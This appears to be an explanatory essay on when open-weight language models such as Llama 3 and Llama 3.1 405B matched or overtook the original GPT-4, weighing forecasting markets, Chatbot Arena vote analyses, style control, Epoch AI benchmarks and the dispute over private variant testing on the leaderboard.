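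JonEzeiza's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* required a model to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three general benchmarks. In the January 2025 copy of the Manifold page, traders put 88% on the second half of 2024 and 2% on the first half. One commenter objected that several open models were already better than GPT-4-0314. In July 2025, the market had eight traders and was still unresolved, and the second half of 2024 was still at 88%.

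Traders also doubted that rival models would match GPT-4 on benchmarks in the first half of 2024. Accrue's *Markets by Michael L* gives a last price of 2% for Mistral releasing a model comparable to GPT-4 on benchmarks by 1 July 2024, and 18% for Meta's Code Llama 70B beating GPT-4 at coding by 1 March. A market on whether an open-source model would be "as good as GPT4" by June 2024 was still at 12% in the January 2025 list. The test in these markets was harder than passing older GPT-4 versions on Chatbot Arena, which Command R+ and Llama 3 70B had done in April.

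### The same question on Metaculus

A very similar question on Metaculus, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), opened on 28 September 2023 with a deadline of 1 January 2025. It specified the original GPT-4 and required the rival model to be "widely available for download", which avoids the argument over licences. More than 100 people took part, and the final community forecast was 99%.

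The question resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and a week before LMSYS published the model's score. Llama 3 70B had clearly passed the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena three months earlier, but that result alone was apparently not enough to resolve the question. The date is consistent with the bets in JonEzeiza's market and with tk's choice of model. Metaculus' broader question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which had a deadline at the end of 2026, also resolved Yes, with 63 forecasters at 99%.

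Metaculus users expected GPT-4 to lose first place on the leaderboard slightly later than it did. NMorrison (2023) opened the question, *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top*, in September 2023. The community forecast was 19 April 2024, and the question resolved to 26 March, when Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, took the lead.

On 22 December 2024, the 38 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the highest Elo LLM on Chatbot Arena be non-proprietary during 2024?* put the probability at 0.1%. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) used a definition of the frontier other than first place on the leaderboard and had separate parts for several years. It resolved No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the 2026 part, and MarlonK's market was also annulled.

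## What outranking GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena showed about ability

A Chatbot Arena score reflects only which answers visitors prefer, so Llama 3 70B's lead over the original GPT-4 didn't settle which model was more capable. More capable models usually win more votes, but friendliness and long answers may win votes too, and the result depends on what people ask.

### Where Llama 3 won and lost

In May 2024, LMSYS examined why visitors were rating Llama 3 70B about as highly as the best closed models. It analyzed Llama 3's battles against Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 was about as close to Claude and Gemini as to GPT-4 Turbo. Excluding ties, it won 51.28% of its battles against Claude and 50.06% against Gemini.

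These averages hid large differences between prompts. Llama 3 did well on brainstorming and writing, and badly on maths and translation. It did best on data processing, but that category had only 19 examples.

LMSYS also had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria for difficulty, such as whether it asked for a specific output, needed specialist knowledge or involved several levels of reasoning. In 1,000 battles against the top three models, Llama 3's win rate fell as prompts met more of the criteria. LMSYS describes the drop as "from a high 50% win rate to a low 40% win rate", presumably meaning from the high fifties to the low forties. On open-ended creative prompts, the win rate was about 60%.

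About 27% of battles in a separate sample counted as hard, so most votes came from prompts on which Llama 3 was relatively strong. The mix of prompts can determine whether a model finishes ahead or behind. For example, a model that wins 57% of easy battles and 42% of hard ones would win 53% overall if 27% of prompts were hard, but just under 50% if half were.

LMSYS checked whether duplicate prompts or heavy voters explained the result, and found that both had little effect. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them changed none of the five win rates by more than 1.4 percentage points. Between 24 April and 1 May, 7,591 people voted in Llama 3's 12,719 battles, and one of them voted 65 times. Giving each person equal weight moved Llama 3's win rate against all opponents from 54.1% to 54.3%, with ties counted as half a win.

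Tone is harder to rule out as a reason for Llama 3's wins. Llama 3 used more exclamation marks than its rivals, and GPT-3.5, which LMSYS used as a judge, rated Llama 3's answers as more positive, friendly and conversational. These traits were only slightly more common in the battles Llama 3 won, and that doesn't show that friendliness won votes, since creative prompts could have led to both chattier answers and more wins.

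All five opponents were newer than the two GPT-4 versions that Llama 3 had outranked, so the study doesn't show how Llama 3 compared with the original GPT-4 on hard prompts. Llama 3 may not have dropped as much against the original, because GPT-4 Turbo may have improved most on those prompts. But Llama 3's 20-point lead over the original corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, which is 3 points above even. The differences between easy and hard prompts in the study were several times larger than that, so Llama 3 could have led overall and still been weaker on hard prompts.

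### Length and formatting

By August, LMSYS had a way to estimate how much of a model's score came from the look of its answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, style control, which adds terms for style to the usual calculation:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes. The calculation estimates the strengths and coefficients together, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length of its answers would predict.

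LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' combined total. Before a final rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as 20/1,020, or about 0.02, between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 20/60, or about 0.33, between answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists.

The table gives selected ranks without and with style control. The second pair of columns covers only hard prompts.

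| Model | Overall | Overall, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| **Athene-70B** | 16 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 17 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B stayed above every GPT-4 Turbo version in both comparisons. LMSYS wrote that it rose "substantially", but its rank did not change overall and improved by only one place on hard prompts. The Turbo versions gained more, and GPT-4-1106-preview went from ten places behind Llama to five. Llama therefore keeps the lead it took in July after the correction, but the lead is smaller.

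Other open-weight models depended more on style. Athene-70B went from one place above GPT-4-0125-preview to four places below it overall, although it stayed ahead on hard prompts. Nemotron-70B dropped much further in October. Closed models also depended on style. GPT-4o mini, which had shared 6th place with Llama 3.1 405B, dropped to 11th.

LMSYS's comparison covers 20 models in each category but leaves out Llama 3 70B, the original GPT-4 and all Qwen models. It therefore doesn't show whether style helped Llama 3 70B pass the original GPT-4 in the spring.

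The correction can also take away credit that an answer deserves. Working through a problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better, and LMSYS acknowledged that its method can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The first version also ignored tone, the trait that stood out in Llama 3's answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and positive or negative sentiment.

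### Tests with right answers

Benchmarks offer a check that doesn't depend on visitors' tastes. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives more weight to the most informative tests. The index leaves out Elo-style ratings, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so Arena votes don't affect it. Like Arena scores, index values are only meaningful in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

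The table lists Arena scores from late July 2024 alongside results from Epoch AI's pages *Llama 3-70B*, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)*, *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* and *Llama 3.1-405B*. One Qwen2 result comes from *Qwen2.5-72B*. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in a collection of competition math problems.

| Model | Arena score | Epoch index | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
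|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1286 | 128 | 84% | 49% | 51% |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 1262 | 128 | 85% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | 1256 | 126 | 81% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 1245 | 125 | 80% | 42% | 40% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 1206 | 121 | 79% | 41% | 23% |
| **Qwen2-72B** | 1187 | 122 | – | – | 39% |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1186 | 122 | 86% | 36% | – |
| GPT-4-0613 | About 1159 | 120 | 82% | 31% | – |

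The two measures give the same broad order. Llama 3 70B is near the older GPT-4 versions and well below GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B is slightly above GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2-72B is level with the original GPT-4 on both measures. Its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, has an index of 127, one point above the April GPT-4 Turbo.

Llama 3 70B, which overtook the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in spring 2024, leads it there by 20 points but is one point behind it on Epoch AI's index. The one-point gap means little, because Epoch AI gives a later version of GPT-4o a score of about 129 with an interval from 127 to 133, and with margins of that size Llama 3 and both older GPT-4 versions are practically tied. Individual tests are also split, with GPT-4 ahead on MMLU and Llama 3 ahead on GPQA Diamond. These results suggest that Llama 3 70B had roughly caught up with the original GPT-4, and that its Arena lead showed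 that visitors preferred its answers.

Models with similar Arena results can differ widely in maths ability. Llama 3 70B won almost 48% of its battles with the April GPT-4 Turbo, but it solved only 23% of the hardest maths problems, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 47%. This fits LMSYS's finding that Llama 3 did worse on maths and difficult prompts. Most visitors didn't ask questions hard enough for this difference to decide their vote.

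A second index supports the Arena result for Llama 3.1 405B. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find when a public closed model had first matched each open one. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released on 23 July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, on 13 May, so on this measure Llama 3.1 405B had passed every earlier version of GPT-4.

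Benchmarks are also imperfect, because developers can train for particular tests or publish only their best results. Epoch warns that its index may overrate some models for these reasons. It reduces the effect of selective publication by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Agreement between benchmarks and votes is therefore more convincing than either alone.

### Private tests and unequal data

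Developers can also try to do well on Chatbot Arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the leaderboard's operators made this easier for a few large companies. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had competed on the leaderboard with Command R+ and other models, so they had a stake in the matter.

Their best-known finding was that a company could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each scored and publish only the best. Because every score contains some luck, the highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if the variants are equally good. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They identified the makers mainly by asking the models who had built them, so some attributions could be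 wrong.

The researchers tested the tactic by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but the tactic works by picking the higher of two noisy scores. LMArena's better argument is that new votes after release gradually remove the advantage of a lucky score.

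The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced gains of 50 to 100 points, though their paper is inconsistent about how many variants this takes. LMArena objected that the result depended on the researchers' assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as votes accumulate. LMArena also denied favouritism, saying that every developer could test variants and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. It promised to state the rule on multiple variants more clearly and to mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional.

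The count of 27 variants is for Llama 4 in 2025, so it is not evidence about Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing began earlier, because Google and OpenAI exchanged first place three times within about a week in November 2024, but this evidence is circumstantial and involves closed models. If 11 points of Llama 3.1 405B's score in July 2024 had come from private testing, subtracting them would have erased its 6-point lead over the newest GPT-4 Turbo and cut its 12-point lead over GPT-4-1106-preview to 1 point. Llama 3 70B's 20-point lead over the original GPT-4 would have survived the same deduction.

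Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of Arena battles from January 2024 to spring 2025, because a developer that serves its own model can collect the prompts visitors send to it. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI had 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. Another 41 models that the researchers classed as fully open source together had 8.9%.

LMArena replied that open models had 40.9% of the data and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Much of this dispute is about how to categorize models. The paper's two groups of open models together had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve the experience for visitors.

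Researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a small Llama 3.1 model. With 70% Arena data, the win rate rose to 49.9%, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that a fixed test with an AI judge is not Chatbot Arena, so the higher win rate doesn't establish a gain on the real leaderboard. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without gaining general knowledge.

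If closed developers used their extra data in this way, it would have hurt open-weight models in the 2024 rankings, and the fact that some still outranked GPT-4 would understate their progress. This applies more to Cohere's and Alibaba's models than to Llama, because Meta was among the four developers with the most data.

Raschka calculated that, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.
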